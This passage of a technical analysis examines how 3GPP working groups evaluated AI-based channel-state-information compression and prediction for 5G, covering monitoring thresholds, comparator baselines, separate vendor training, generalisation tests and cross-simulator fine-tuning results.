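The choice of threshold affects what the figures mean. If the conventional method has an SGCS of 0.80, an improvement of 2.6 to 8.8 per cent adds between 0.02 and 0.07. A monitor that may be wrong by almost 0.1 can detect a serious failure, but cannot reliably show whether the AI still beats the conventional method. Only the strictest threshold comes close to testing for that, and the companies' results differ most at that threshold. With setting 6, one source's monitor was within 0.02 of the ideal score on 13 per cent of samples and another's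 on 72 per cent.

### What companies could choose

RAN1 settled more of the reporting than of the experiment itself. Its main decisions on CSI compression divide roughly as follows:

| Part of the protocol | What RAN1 specified | What companies chose |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Parameters for generating it | The simulator, and any additional data from other sources |
| Scores | SGCS for calibration, throughput and feedback overhead | Whether to add NMSE or other metrics |
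| AI model | An encoder in the device and a decoder in the base station | Architecture, training objective, and processing before and after the model |
| Comparison scheme | A short list of conventional methods | Which one to use |
| Conversion to bits | Rounding during training, for calibration | The method of rounding, and whether to submit other results |
| Data-rate advice to the base station | Five ways to calculate it | Which one to use |
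| Monitoring | The three steps and three thresholds | The number of samples, and the limit in the optional version |

For most of the choices in the right-hand column, 3GPP asked companies to report what they did. Sometimes companies made the same choice without a rule requiring it. For example, the protocol allows either the raw channel or the vectors derived from it as the model's input, but all 24 sources that reported their input type used the vectors. Lin attributes the greater interest in this approach to its fit with the existing 5G feedback system.

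Another choice, whether to include rounding in training, could reverse a result. An encoder produces continuous numbers, which the device must round to send as bits. When companies trained a model without rounding and then rounded each number separately in the test, six sources found SGCS 2.4 to 43.2 per cent lower than with the conventional method. When they included a fixed method of rounding in training, five sources found it 3.9 to 8.64 per cent higher. Without knowing how the models were trained, a reader might conclude that companies disagreed about whether AI compression worked.

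How sources calculated data-rate advice had a similar effect. 3GPP recorded that one source found a significant gain or a significant loss with up to four layers because of how it chose the data rate and number of layers. As with RAN4's amplifier models, disclosing the methods helps explain such a result but does not make it comparable with the others.

### How RAN1 compared the results

RAN1 collected the results in spreadsheets, with separate tables for basic compression, generalisation, training by several vendors and CSI prediction. It also recommended a common starting configuration. For basic compression, this meant the same type of input, unrounded training data, one model for all layers and SGCS as the score. Companies could then submit variations.

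The group summarised the submissions as ranges and listed outliers separately. For small reports and one layer, for instance, most sources found SGCS gains of 2.6 to 8.8 per cent, while others found no gain or gains of 10.2 to 11.6 per cent. In heavily loaded networks with one layer, most throughput gains were between 0.23 and 9 per cent, but the outliers reached 21.5 per cent.

This method keeps an unusual result in the record without letting it dominate the conclusion. But the majority may share a mistake, and an outlier may come from a better model. The number of sources also varies widely, from eleven for the main throughput range in heavily loaded networks with up to two layers to only three for up to four layers. A range based on so few submissions is a weak guide to what another company would find.

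### The same settings, different data

RAN1 specified how to generate data but did not issue a common dataset. Gao and colleagues list the lack of a common dataset and the lack of a recommended model among the main obstacles to comparing AI models for mobile networks. Existing public datasets would not have filled the gap easily. Those that trace signals through a digital map, such as DeepMIMO, do not model changes over time. Among measured datasets, DeepSense 6G has no indoor data, and DICHASUS does not cover the higher 5G frequency bands.

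RAN1 encouraged companies to align their simulation parameters as a starting point and allowed additional results from other data. RAN4 later showed that shared parameters alone could guarantee little alignment. Its Release 19 study examined whether companies could train their own encoders to work with a shared decoder. The participants first generated data under agreed settings and trained pairs of encoders and decoders. They then exchanged models and datasets in common file formats so they could test one another's work directly.

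RAN4 picked three of the decoders, with low, medium and high average SGCS, and froze them. Other companies trained encoders to work with each one. According to 3GPP, SGCS varied by as much as 30 to 50 per cent depending on which company's data they used for training and testing. The agreed settings still allowed either realistic or ideal channel measurement, which may explain some of the difference.

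The group also combined data from MediaTek, Ericsson, Vivo, Oppo and Nokia into a "mixed dataset". It trained a decoder on this data, froze it, and again had companies train their own encoders:

| Encoder's training data | Test data | Variation around the average SGCS | Without the outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Mixed | −2% to +1.4% | Not given |
| Company's own | Mixed | About ±4% | ±1.5% |
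| Company's own | Company's own | −40% to +13% | About −8% to +5% |

The last two rows differ only in their test data, yet the variation is several times as large when each company tests on its own data. This suggests that a shared test set could remove much of the disagreement, even if companies kept their training data and models private. But in a related exercise, where companies also trained their own decoders on the mixed data, some found about the same variation whether they tested on the mixed data or their own.

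Differences between datasets probably distorted RAN1's earlier results less than a spread of 30 to 50 per cent suggests. RAN1 mostly reported how much AI improved on a conventional method under the same conditions. If one company's simulated channels are harder to compress, both methods should score lower, so some of the effect cancels out. It may not cancel completely, because a neural network can learn patterns in one company's data that a conventional method cannot use. RAN1's percentage gains are therefore easier to compare across companies than raw SGCS scores, but a difference of a few points between two companies is weak evidence that one has the better model.

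A common dataset also would not show how well a model works outside a simulator. All five contributions to the mixed dataset were simulated, so the close agreement shows that companies could reproduce one another's scores on simulated channels. Gao and colleagues warn that statistical simulations may simplify real hardware and surroundings.

RAN4 concluded that members would need to align their datasets before agreeing on a shared encoder or decoder. They had a practical reason to do so by February 2026, because CSI compression had moved from study to binding work, according to 3GPP's *FL summary 1 on CSI compression via two-sided model* (2026).

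## What serves as the baseline when no reference model is agreed?

In RAN1's study, a conventional method served as the reference for measuring gains, because the group never chose a shared AI model. The report also uses "baseline" in other senses, which are easy to confuse.

### Four meanings of one word

| Meaning | Example in the study | What a comparison with it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Default setting | A dense city at 2 GHz | Nothing; it only gives companies a common starting point |
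| Method to beat | The Release 16 Type II codebook | Whether AI improves on what the standard already offers |
| Upper bound | An encoder and decoder trained together | How much performance a more practical arrangement loses |
| Shared AI model for calibration | None | Whether two companies' simulators and data agree |

3GPP sometimes uses "baseline" in two of these senses at once. It calls unrounded training data the "baseline/upper-bound", and it lets companies add a throughput "baseline" that uses uncompressed CSI, which is also an upper bound. A model described as "within 2 per cent of the baseline" could therefore nearly match the ideal or fall just short of an old method.

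An upper bound in this sense can be exceeded. Some companies trained one decoder with several encoders and scored slightly higher than with a single jointly trained pair, which was supposed to be the best case.

### The calibration model that RAN1 never chose

Under the mandate, members were to consider a shared AI model for calibration and leave specific models to the companies. These instructions are compatible, since members could agree on a model for checking their simulators without requiring anyone to put it in a phone. But they are also in tension, because a model that every company had already built and tested would have had an advantage if 3GPP later decided to standardise one.

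To calibrate, every company would run the same trained model on its own simulated channels. If the model scored 0.75 at one company and 0.60 at another, the difference would have to come from the channels or the simulators.

RAN1 relied on its common starting configuration instead. Gao and colleagues note that published comparisons of AI models for channel prediction conflict.

Without a shared reference model, companies' results are hard to compare. In 3GPP's summary of figures submitted in February 2026, four companies give SGCS scores for a compressed report of 64 bits per layer, with each number in it rounded separately to two bits. Futurewei's score was 0.62, ZTE's 0.745, Vivo's 0.77 and MediaTek's 0.84. MediaTek's score is 35 per cent higher than Futurewei's, whereas most companies in the Release 18 study found that AI beat the conventional method by less than 9 per cent on a single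 layer. MediaTek may have had a better network or easier channels, but readers cannot tell which from the scores alone.

3GPP had no agreed reference model during the study but is now writing one. The Release 20 work item calls for a "fully defined/specified reference model", and 3GPP's *WF on [119][214] NR_AIML_air_Ph2* (2026), a RAN4 draft from May, records agreement on its approximate size. The encoder has four transformer blocks, the same kind of unit that language models use, although members are still studying whether two or three would be enough. The decoder also starts with four, and companies will check whether a larger one performs substantially better.

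A sample calculation in the draft puts the encoder at about 278,000 parameters, while most encoders in the Release 18 study had between 1 million and 13 million. The gains that supported the case for standardisation therefore came mainly from much larger models than the one RAN4 is specifying. The small encoder may do nearly as well, but that can't be determined from the study's percentages.

### The conventional codebook

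A codebook is a set of antenna settings predefined by the standard. The phone sends a short code for the settings that suit its channel, and the base station looks them up. A Type I report essentially describes one beam. A Type II report combines several beams and gives the strength and timing of each, which takes more bits but describes a channel with several strong reflections more accurately. Release 16 shortened Type II reports by exploiting similarities between neighbouring slices of the frequency band. Release 17 added a version in which the base station works out some of this information from the phone's transmissions, since signals follow much the same paths in both directions.

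RAN1 let companies choose between the Release 16 and Release 17 versions of Type II, and recommended Release 16 for calibrating results. Type I was optional, to be considered only if it outperformed Type II. A company that chose Release 17 had to treat the information from the phone's transmissions in the same way for both the AI method and Type II. Otherwise the AI method could have scored better because it had information that Type II lacked.

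3GPP's summary of the compression results lists observations only for the comparison with Release 16, not for those with Type I or Release 17. It also does not compare the complexity of AI with that of the codebook, although that comparison was part of the mandate. The study can therefore show by what percentage AI beats the codebook, but not how much extra computation each percentage point requires.

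The way companies counted feedback may also have favored the AI method. They had to count the largest allowed report size for both methods, even though a Type II report can be shorter when some of its components are zero. Giving the codebook's actual usage as well was optional.

Conventional methods also improve. When RAN1 continued the study in Release 19, 3GPP suggested comparing combined compression and prediction with a non-AI approach from Release 18. A gain over the Release 16 codebook is weak evidence that AI would beat that newer method.

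### What companies found for compression

Most gains over the Release 16 codebook were modest. The table gives 3GPP's ranges for networks at least 70 per cent loaded, excluding outliers, with the number of sources in brackets. "Slowest users" refers to the data rate that 95 per cent of users exceed.

| Measure | Layers | Small reports | Medium reports | Large reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average throughput | 1 | 0.38–9% (9) | 0.62–5% (8) | 0.23–6% (8) |
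| Average throughput | Up to 2 | 5–15% (11) | 3–9% (11) | −0.2–12% (10) |
| Average throughput | Up to 4 | 3–17% (3) | 6.64–17% (2) | −1–8.4% (3) |
| Slowest users | 1 | 4–20.43% (8) | 1–10.13% (7) | 0.85–8% (8) |
| Slowest users | Up to 2 | 10.26–24% (6) | 9–15.02% (6) | −1.3–13.67% (8) |
| Slowest users | Up to 4 | 5.8–31% (3) | 10.2–30% (2) | 2–15% (3) |

The gains vary partly because test conditions differed. Gains tend to be smaller for large reports, probably because the codebook then has enough bits to describe the channel well. They are usually larger in busy networks, where accurate CSI helps the base station keep users' signals apart. With up to two layers and small reports, for example, average throughput rose by 1 to 6 per cent in lightly loaded networks and by 5 to 15 per cent in heavily loaded ones.

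But companies' results also differed under nominally identical conditions. For the slowest users in heavily loaded networks with up to two layers, some outliers were losses of 8.1 to 10 per cent. Differences in simulated channels, rounding and model size contribute. The codebook can too, even though it is precisely specified, because companies differ in how they calculate its data-rate advice.

The size of the gain also depends on how a company expresses it. A company can hold the report size constant and measure throughput, or hold throughput constant and count the bits saved. With up to two layers and medium reports, three sources found that AI needed 22 to 52 per cent less feedback, and one put the saving at about 83 per cent. So a company could describe much the same performance as a single-digit percentage increase in throughput or as a halving of feedback.

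### Joint training as the upper bound

All of these gains assume joint training of the encoder and decoder, which is difficult when they belong to competing manufacturers. RAN1 therefore also examined separate training, in which either side can go first. If the network vendor goes first, it trains a complete pair, keeps the decoder, and gives the phone maker a dataset of channels and the matching compressed reports. The phone maker then uses the dataset to train its own compatible encoder.

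Here companies compared their results with those from jointly training the same two networks, instead of with those from the codebook. This isolates the performance lost by training the networks separately.

| Arrangement | Loss of SGCS against joint training |
|---|---|
| Network side first, same type of architecture | 0–1.5% |
| Device side first, same type | 0–2.9% |
| Network side first, different types | 0–5.1% |
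| Device side first, different types | 0.23–2.73% |
| Network side first, one encoder for several decoders | 0–6.64% from most sources, 37.9–87% from five |
| Device side first, one decoder for several encoders | 0–4.96% from most sources, 11.56–73.7% from two |

The very large losses arose when one half had to work with several partners. According to 3GPP, companies that avoided these losses with several decoders may have used special handling, such as an extra layer that adapts the encoder to each decoder. The amount of shared data also matters. Four sources found a further loss of 0.6 to 4.83 per cent when the second company trained on a much smaller dataset than the first.

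Even a 5 per cent loss relative to the upper bound can erase the advantage over the codebook. If joint training scores 5 per cent above the codebook and separate training scores 5.1 per cent below joint training, separate training reaches 1.05 × 0.949 = 0.996 of the codebook's score, which is slightly worse than using no AI.

### Two comparators for prediction

CSI prediction offers the clearest test of how much the comparator matters, because RAN1 used a weak one and a stronger one in the same study. The weak method makes no prediction: the base station simply keeps using the latest report. The stronger one extrapolates from past measurements with standard statistical tools, either auto-regression or a Kalman filter. For devices at 30 or 60 km/h with bursts of traffic, companies found these changes in average throughput:

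| Comparator | Gains from AI | Losses from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Latest report, unchanged | 1.2–4.9% (4 sources), 5.3–10.58% (2), 15.1–23.5% (2) | 1.3–13.8% (1) |
| Auto-regression or Kalman filter | 0.7–7% (3) | 0.1–2.4% (2), 3–17% (1) |

AI prediction looks like a clear success when compared with simply using the latest report, but when it was compared with a conventional predictor, as many sources found a loss as a gain. Fewer companies submitted this harder comparison, and they may not be typical of the rest. Still, much of the apparent benefit of AI seems to come from using any predictor at all, rather than from using AI.

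The SGCS results, which use only the weak comparator, vary even more. At 30 km/h, one source found a loss of 5.5 per cent and another a gain of 76.6 per cent. Gains were generally largest at that speed. At 10 km/h the latest report is probably still nearly right, and at 60 km/h the channel may change too quickly for the AI to predict. Companies also got different results when they predicted 10 milliseconds ahead instead of 5, with the gain falling for five sources and rising for two.

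RAN1 also allowed comparison with an AI predictor that a phone maker can already build without cooperation from the network. This comparison bears more directly on whether to standardise anything, because the case for a standard depends on how much cooperation improves on that predictor. RAN1 had companies represent the comparison through generalisation tests, assuming that a phone without network support would have a model less closely matched to its surroundings.

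### How the comparator makes a headline

In February 2025, the German test equipment maker Rohde & Schwarz (2025) announced that AI compression had raised throughput by 51 per cent in its work with Qualcomm. Qualcomm supplied an encoder running on a phone-sized device, while Rohde & Schwarz's tester simulated the base station and ran the decoder. The companies trained the encoder and decoder separately and used specified reference models to keep them compatible.

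The comparator was Release 15 Type I feedback with wideband precoding. Wideband precoding applies one antenna setting across the whole channel, while the study's comparator can adjust the setting for each slice of frequency.

Suppose the Type I link carried 100 megabits per second and the AI link carried 51 per cent more, or 151. If a Type II link carried 137, the AI link's gain over it would be about 10 per cent. The 137 is invented, because the companies published no result for Type II, but it shows how the 51 per cent gain and the study's much smaller gains could both be correct.

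The comparator may not explain the whole difference. The demonstration used eight transmitting and four receiving antennas on a single test link, while RAN1's default was a simulated network with 16 or 32 antenna ports at each base station. The demonstration also provided evidence, which the simulations could not, that two companies' separately trained models can work together on real hardware. The 51 per cent figure might even be more relevant to an operator whose network still uses Type I.

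The press release states its comparator clearly. Rohde & Schwarz's *ML-based CSI-RS feedback enhancements*, a later web page about the same project, describes the gain only as 51 per cent "compared to standard 5G", a term that also covers Type II.

Other companies describe their baselines in similarly broad terms. Samsung Research's *Large Scale AI CSI Compression for 6G FR3* reports a 34.7 per cent gain over "the codebook baseline" in an over-the-air test with 256 antenna ports. In a 2026 announcement in CIO Influence, *Keysight Demonstrates 5G-Advanced AI-Powered Channel State Information Compression*, Keysight claims a gain of more than 40 per cent over "standardized channel feedback" with four layers. Either phrase could refer to Type I or Type II.

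### One reference for every 6G waveform

For 6G, RAN1 has deliberately chosen an old comparator. Phones need to transmit efficiently in the band around 7 GHz, where signals fade faster than in most 5G bands. A signal with high peaks forces the phone to turn down its amplifier to avoid distortion, which shortens its range. Members have proposed several ways to lower the peaks, some with conventional signal processing and others with AI.

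According to Ofinno's *6G Takes Shape in Gothenburg and Goa* (2026), RAN1 agreed in February to measure every candidate against DFT-s-OFDM, an uplink waveform from Release 15. Samsung and Vivo had pushed to include AI, while Qualcomm and others wanted to focus on conventional techniques. The group allowed both and planned to use simulations to narrow the list.

A dated reference does less harm here than in the 51 per cent demonstration, because the conventional candidates are measured against it too. If the best of them gains 1.5 decibels over the Release 15 waveform and an AI method gains 2, the AI method's real advantage is half a decibel, and an advocate who quoted only the 2 decibels would still be exaggerating. The subtraction is valid only if both results use the same assumptions, and RAN4's trouble with amplifier models shows how easily those can differ.

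### Who benefits from a weak baseline

A weak baseline makes the gain from a new method look larger, which helps whoever is selling or proposing it. Test equipment makers and chip companies can advertise the larger gain, and supporters of a new work item can use it to argue for starting the work. A strong baseline protects companies that would have to pay for extra processing in every phone for a small gain. The same company can be on either side, as Qualcomm was when it promoted AI for CSI feedback and resisted it for waveforms.

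However, the strongest comparator is not always the best choice. A company's private conventional algorithm may outperform the Release 16 codebook, but nobody else can reproduce that algorithm. The codebook is public, and members had agreed to it before anyone compared it with AI. This makes it a reasonable main comparator for compression, provided that companies also report results for newer conventional methods where these exist.

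There are good reasons not to specify the AI models. Phone makers can fit a network to their own chips, and studying many designs reveals more about what AI can achieve than studying one. Companies also want to protect their work. 3GPP's *FL summary # 1 for inter-vendor training collaboration* (2025) records that Huawei, Ericsson and Panasonic opposed sharing model structure or design details, while Apple, Qualcomm, Xiaomi and others supported sharing some of this information to help phone makers train compatible encoders.

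These arguments apply to the models companies put in their products. They are much weaker against a model used only for calibration, which does not need to be efficient or even particularly good. RAN1 could have picked a simple published network that no company intended to sell. If every company had run it alongside its own model, they could have seen whose simulated channels were easier to compress without learning anything about a competitor's design.

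## How is generalisation tested, and what have the tests shown?

A model can beat the codebook on channels like those it trained on but do worse than the codebook when the phone enters a different kind of place. RAN1 therefore asked companies to test their models under changed conditions, and 3GPP wanted the study's conclusions on CSI feedback to rest on such tests. It defined three cases and an optional fourth set-up.

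### Three cases and a fine-tuning option

Suppose a company trains a CSI compression model on simulated city streets and wants to know how well it would work in an office.

| Set-up | 3GPP's label | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched test | Case 1 | City streets | City streets |
| Direct transfer | Case 2 | City streets | Office |
| Mixed training | Case 3 | City streets and offices together | Either one alone |
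| Fine-tuning | No number for CSI, Case 2A for beams | City streets, then some office data | Office |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on data from the new condition. Mixed training uses data from the original and new conditions together from the start.

Gao and colleagues list four cases with much the same set-ups as 3GPP's, but number them differently. Their Case 3 is fine-tuning and their Case 4 is mixed training, so the meaning of "passed Case 3" depends on which numbering is used.

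RAN1 measured the loss from direct transfer by comparing the transferred model with a model trained on the test condition. For example, if a model trained on city streets scores 0.85 there and 0.72 in an office, while a model trained in the office scores 0.80 there, the loss is 0.08 out of 0.80, or 10 per cent. Comparing the transferred model's own two scores, 0.72 and 0.85, would give a loss of 15 per cent, but part of that gap arises because the office is harder for any model.

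### What companies varied

3GPP separates scenarios, which describe the surroundings, from configurations, which describe the equipment's settings. For CSI compression, the scenarios included deployment type, the share of users indoors, carrier frequency and how antenna elements connect to ports. The configurations included bandwidth, the size of the compressed report and the number of antenna ports. For CSI prediction, the main variable was the phone's speed.

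Changing the configuration can prevent a model from running. A neural network normally takes a fixed number of inputs, and a base station with 16 ports supplies half as many as one with 32. The simplest solution is to use a separate model for each size, which RAN1 used as the benchmark. But with two port counts, three report sizes and two bandwidths, a phone would need 12 models.

Companies found several ways to make one model fit different sizes:

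- They padded a short input with zeros or cut off part of a long output.
- They added a small adaptation layer that converts each size to the one the rest of the network expects.
- They changed how finely the encoder rounds its numbers, which changes the length of the report without changing the network.

None of these was clearly best. With mixed training over several report sizes, six sources used padding or truncation and reported SGCS losses of up to 5.9 per cent. Six others used an adaptation layer and reported losses of up to 4.78 per cent. Some results in both groups showed a small gain.

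### Where CSI compression transferred and where it failed

The most thorough tests covered the type of deployment. Companies simulated large city cells with antennas above the rooftops, small cells at street level, and indoor sites with the base station inside the building. The table shows 3GPP's figures for direct transfer, with the number of sources in brackets. A source that submitted several results can appear twice in the same row.

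| Trained on | Tested on | Little or no loss of SGCS | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large city cells | Street-level cells | Under 1.5% (10) | 1.7–8.1% (9) |
| Street-level cells | Large city cells | Under 1.6% (9) | 1.69–21.1% (10) |
| Large city cells | Indoor site | Under 0.6% (2) | 1.74–31.6% (3) |
| Street-level cells | Indoor site | None | 1.44–2.41% (1), 27.8–32.86% (2) |
| Indoor site | Large city cells | None | 5.55–27.7% (5) |
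| Indoor site | Street-level cells | None | 8.63–20% (3) |

Models trained at an indoor site failed outdoors in every source that tested this. Outdoor models sometimes worked indoors, but companies disagreed sharply about how often. Two companies could run the same named test and report losses of 2 per cent and 30 per cent, so one company's result is a poor guide.

Mixed training largely solved the problem. When the training data included the test condition, 15 sources found losses of no more than 4 per cent, and ten of them also found some gains. Four entries still showed larger losses, up to 6.7 per cent. The pattern was similar for most other changes:

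| What changed | Loss under direct transfer | Loss after mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| From outdoor to indoor users | 1.9–11.5% (7) | 0–1.54% (6), up to 3.9% (2) |
| From indoor to outdoor users | Under 1.11% (7) | As above, without the larger losses |
| Frequency, between 2 GHz and 3.5 or 4 GHz | Under 1.1% in most results, up to 6.6% (2) | 0–1.2% (4), up to 4.9% (1) |
| Arrangement of 32 antenna ports | 7–36.1% (2) | 0–4.4% (4) |
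| From 32 to 16 antenna ports | 3.37–21.8% (4) | 0–3.94% (9), up to 9.76% (2) |
| Size of the compressed report | 5.3–14.7% (2) | 0–5.9% (13), up to 14.22% (2) |
| Bandwidth | Under 1.3% (2), over 2.5% (1) | 0–2.97% (3), 5.4% (1) |

Models trained on indoor users transferred well, which seems to contradict the results for deployment types. But at an indoor site both ends of the link are in the building, while an indoor user in this test is connected to a base station outside. The signal to that user passes through walls and probably arrives by a wider variety of paths than a signal to an outdoor user, so a model that can compress it may also compress outdoor channels well.

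Doubling the frequency while keeping the same antenna layout did little harm, but rearranging the antenna ports did a great deal. All the arrangements had 32 ports, for example in two rows of eight or four rows of four, with two polarisations. The model's input was the same size each time, but the numbers in it referred to antennas in different positions. A model that has learned how neighbouring antennas relate then applies those relationships to the wrong neighbours.

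3GPP's protocol sets no pass mark, and its verdicts on these figures are not entirely consistent. For deployment types, 3GPP calls a 3 per cent loss "moderate" degradation after direct transfer, but after mixed training it includes the same loss in the range it describes as achieving generalised performance. For report sizes, that range extends to 5.9 per cent.

As with separate training, losses of a few per cent can remove most of the model's advantage over the codebook, which isn't trained and so isn't affected by a mismatch between training and test data. If a matched model is 5 per cent ahead, a 4 per cent loss from mixed training leaves it less than 1 per cent ahead. A transfer loss of 10 per cent would leave it about 5 per cent behind. RAN1 summarised the generalisation results only against other AI models, so readers have to compare them with the codebook themselves.

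### Prediction at the wrong speed

CSI prediction generalised much less well. A predictor learns how the channel changes between measurements, which depends on how far the phone moves in that time. At 2 GHz the radio wavelength is about 15 cm. In the 5 milliseconds between reports, a phone travelling at 10 km/h moves 1.4 cm, about a tenth of a wavelength. At 60 km/h it moves 8.3 cm, more than half a wavelength, which is enough to change the channel substantially.

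Companies trained models at one speed and tested them at another. 3GPP reports these losses of SGCS:

| Test speed | Training speed | Direct transfer | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 30 km/h | Under 1.4% (2), 11.3–13.4% (1) | 0.2–1.7% (4) |
| 10 km/h | 60 or 120 km/h | 2.3% (1), 5.5–61% (3) | As above |
| 30 km/h | 10, 60 or 120 km/h | 2.01–4.62% (2), 5–72.37% (9) | Up to 1.34% (5), 4.07–4.2% (2) |
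| 60 km/h | 10, 30 or 120 km/h | 3% (1), 7.8–76.85% (10) | 0.05–2% (4), 3.76–4.65% (2) |
| 120 km/h | 30 or 60 km/h | 3.4% (1), 7.55–56.3% (5) | 2–4.45% (4) |

The mixed-training column leaves out results from six companies that still found losses of 5 to 43.6 per cent at 10, 30 or 60 km/h with mixed training. Mixing generally improved on direct transfer even for them, but it is hard to call the problem solved when so many companies could not reproduce the good result.

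A network could avoid some of the difficulty by estimating a phone's speed and choosing a predictor to match. That would suit the simulated devices, which moved at one fixed speed in training and testing, but a car braking for a junction passes through several speeds in a few seconds.

The study's conclusions about how prediction generalises also cover only speed, not moving a predictor to another type of deployment or another frequency.

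### Beam selection and positioning

For beam selection, companies varied the surroundings, the phone's speed, the antennas and beam sets at both ends, and which beams the phone measures. The choice of measured beams matters because the model infers the best beam from that subset. In matched tests with a quarter of the beams measured, most companies' models chose the best beam at least 70 per cent of the time.

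Those tests used the same subset throughout. Fourteen sources also switched the subset between preset patterns, usually three to five, and found that accuracy fell by no more than about 10 per cent. When the subset was random, two sources found a fall of 10 to 20 per cent and seven found a fall of 20 to 50 per cent. In both experiments, the training data contained the same kind of variation as the test data. Mixed training may therefore work well for a few variants and less well for many, although a random subset may also contain less useful information than a carefully chosen one.

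One source directly tested how well a model trained on clean data handles noisy data, by adding measurement errors with a standard deviation of 3.3 decibels only in the test. A choice counted as correct if it was within 1 decibel of the best beam. When each beam had its own error, accuracy fell by 10 per cent with half the beams measured and by 20 per cent with a quarter measured. When the same error affected every beam, accuracy fell by less than 0.2 per cent, because the ranking of the beams did not change. Other sources found that including errors in the training data made almost no difference.

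Positioning is likely to depend even more on the site. A model that outputs a location directly learns which reflection pattern matches each spot in one building, and the same pattern could correspond to a different location in another building. A model that outputs only an arrival time should have less to relearn. Both can still fail if the base stations' clocks are less well synchronised than in the training data.

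### What fine-tuning recovered

Fine-tuning was optional in RAN1's study. Companies that tried it had to report the size of the new dataset as well as the improvement, because an operator would need to know how much data to collect at each site. For CSI feedback, 3GPP summarises only one fine-tuning result, in which two sources adapted models to a new report size and lost 0 to 2.2 per cent, compared with 5.3 to 14.7 per cent under direct transfer. The range is still in square brackets in the November 2023 draft, which doesn't say how much data was used.

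Gao and colleagues tested fine-tuning more fully, using two channel simulators. DeepMIMO is map-based, while QuaDRiGa draws signal paths at random, much as 3GPP's channel models do. The DeepMIMO data covered an outdoor and an indoor scene, and the QuaDRiGa data covered an indoor factory and a highway.

Performance fell sharply when a model moved from one simulator to the other without further training. The researchers attribute the drop to the mismatch between the two methods. Fine-tuning on data from the second simulator recovered much of the lost performance.

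The comparison within DeepMIMO uses an outdoor scene and an indoor one. The outdoor scene has two streets and an intersection, with 83,775 usable samples at 3.5 GHz. The indoor scene is a 10 by 11 metre conference room with two tables and eight human figures, and has 20,691 samples at 2.4 GHz. Four-fifths of each set went to training and the rest to validation.

The researchers compared four designs. CsiNet and DCRNet use convolutions, which detect local patterns. MNet uses a multilayer perceptron, a simpler type of network. TransNet is a transformer, which can relate any part of the input to any other. The table gives NMSE in decibels for the conference-room tests. A more negative number is better, and a difference of 10 decibels means a tenfold difference in error.

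| Model | Compressed to | Trained indoors | Trained outdoors, no update | Trained outdoors, then fine-tuned indoors | Million operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CsiNet | 1/4 | −20.1 | −9.9 | −23.9 | 5.6 |
| MNet | 1/4 | −28.5 | −10.7 | −29.0 | 4.0 |
| DCRNet | 1/4 | −25.2 | −9.6 | −28.3 | 4.4 |
| TransNet | 1/4 | −25.4 | −10.3 | −26.7 | 35.7 |
| CsiNet | 1/64 | −13.9 | −10.9 | −13.9 | 3.7 |
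| MNet | 1/64 | −22.9 | −11.6 | −24.2 | 2.0 |
| DCRNet | 1/64 | −20.8 | −11.5 | −22.8 | 2.4 |
| TransNet | 1/64 | −22.5 | −10.1 | −24.6 | 33.8 |

At the lighter compression, direct transfer produced 10 to 60 times the error of a model trained indoors. After fine-tuning, the transferred models beat models trained only on the test scene in 22 of 24 comparisons, which covered both directions and three compression levels. They tied in one and lost the other by 0.3 decibels. Gao and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned to compress and reconstruct channels in general during the first round of training.

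That is a good reason to start from an existing model, but it does not show that a small sample from the new site would be enough. The fine-tuning may have used the whole indoor training set of about 16,500 samples, as many as training from scratch. In a real network, the makers of the encoder and decoder might also have to coordinate an update.

The researchers also conclude that attention-based models such as TransNet generalise better across the two simulators with a moderate amount of computation. The DeepMIMO scores only partly support this. Without fine-tuning, TransNet was the worst of the four models in the outdoor scene at 1/4 compression, scoring −5.8 decibels. Fine-tuning improved TransNet the most, partly because its initial scores were so poor. After fine-tuning in the conference room, MNet beat it at 1/4 compression with about a ninth of the operations. TransNet's clearest advantage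 was in the outdoor scene at 1/64 compression, where it reached −21.9 decibels and none of the others did better than −17.6.

CsiNet's results show why RAN1's choice of comparator matters. At 1/64 compression, the version trained outdoors scored −9.6 decibels on the streets and −10.9 in a conference room that was not in its training data (lower is better). Its conference-room score was 1.3 decibels better than its own outdoor score, but 3 decibels worse than the −13.9 of a CsiNet trained indoors.

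The losses Gao and colleagues reported look far worse than most of RAN1's, but they are measured with a different score. For any single vector, SGCS cannot be lower than 1 minus NMSE, so an NMSE of −10 decibels, or 0.1, guarantees an SGCS of at least 0.90. A model could go from −25 to −10 decibels, a thirtyfold increase in error, and lose no more than 10 per cent of its SGCS. The comparison is only rough, because the academic models reconstructed the channel itself, while most of RAN1's reconstructed vectors derived from it. Still, a company can make the same failure look severe or mild by choosing which score to report.

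### Weaknesses in the test design

RAN1 let companies choose which conditions to test, provided that they reported their choice. A company could therefore change only the carrier frequency, which rarely causes trouble, and say that its model generalises. These choices also left some conditions with much less evidence than others. Many results cover models moved between the two kinds of city cell, in both directions, but only three sources tested an indoor-trained model on street-level cells. Only two tested the rearranged antenna ports, which caused some of the largest losses.

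A more basic limitation of mixed training is that the office is no longer unfamiliar once the training set includes office data. The test then measures whether one model can handle several known conditions, which is useful but not what most people would mean by generalisation. The result also depends on the proportions of the mixture, which RAN1 asked companies to report but did not set.

The three cases don't include training on several conditions and testing on another that is absent from the mixture. A company could, for example, train on large city cells and street-level cells and test at an indoor site. This would be closer to how manufacturers are likely to work, since they will train on as many places as they can, but their phones will also be used elsewhere. Direct transfer from a single condition is probably too harsh a test of such a model, and mixed training is too lenient.

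Almost all the data came from simulators, usually 3GPP's own channel models. When a company moved its model from a simulated city to a simulated office, the simulator used different parameters but the same general method to generate channels. A model could therefore do well by learning features that the method produces in every scenario. Gao and colleagues' results make this a serious possibility, because changing the simulator alone introduced the kind of mismatch that moving to real channels would bring. RAN4's trouble with mismatched datasets also suggests this.

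RAN1 also tested one difficulty at a time. Its generalisation tests for compression used an encoder and decoder trained together by one company, and its tests of separate training used familiar conditions. A phone and a base station from different manufacturers, in a place absent from their training data, would face both difficulties. If separate training reduced performance by 3 per cent and the new place reduced it by 5 per cent, the combined loss would be about 8 per cent, provided the effects were independent. They may not be, and the study drew no conclusions about the combination.

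### What a pass allows one to conclude

| Passed test | Reasonable conclusion | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Matched test | The model works in one known condition | Whether it works anywhere else |
| Direct transfer | The model can cope with that particular change | Other changes, including the same one in reverse |
| Mixed training | One model can serve several known conditions | Conditions missing from the mixture |
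| Fine-tuning | The model is a good starting point for the new condition, given enough data | Its performance before the update, and whether it still works in the old condition |

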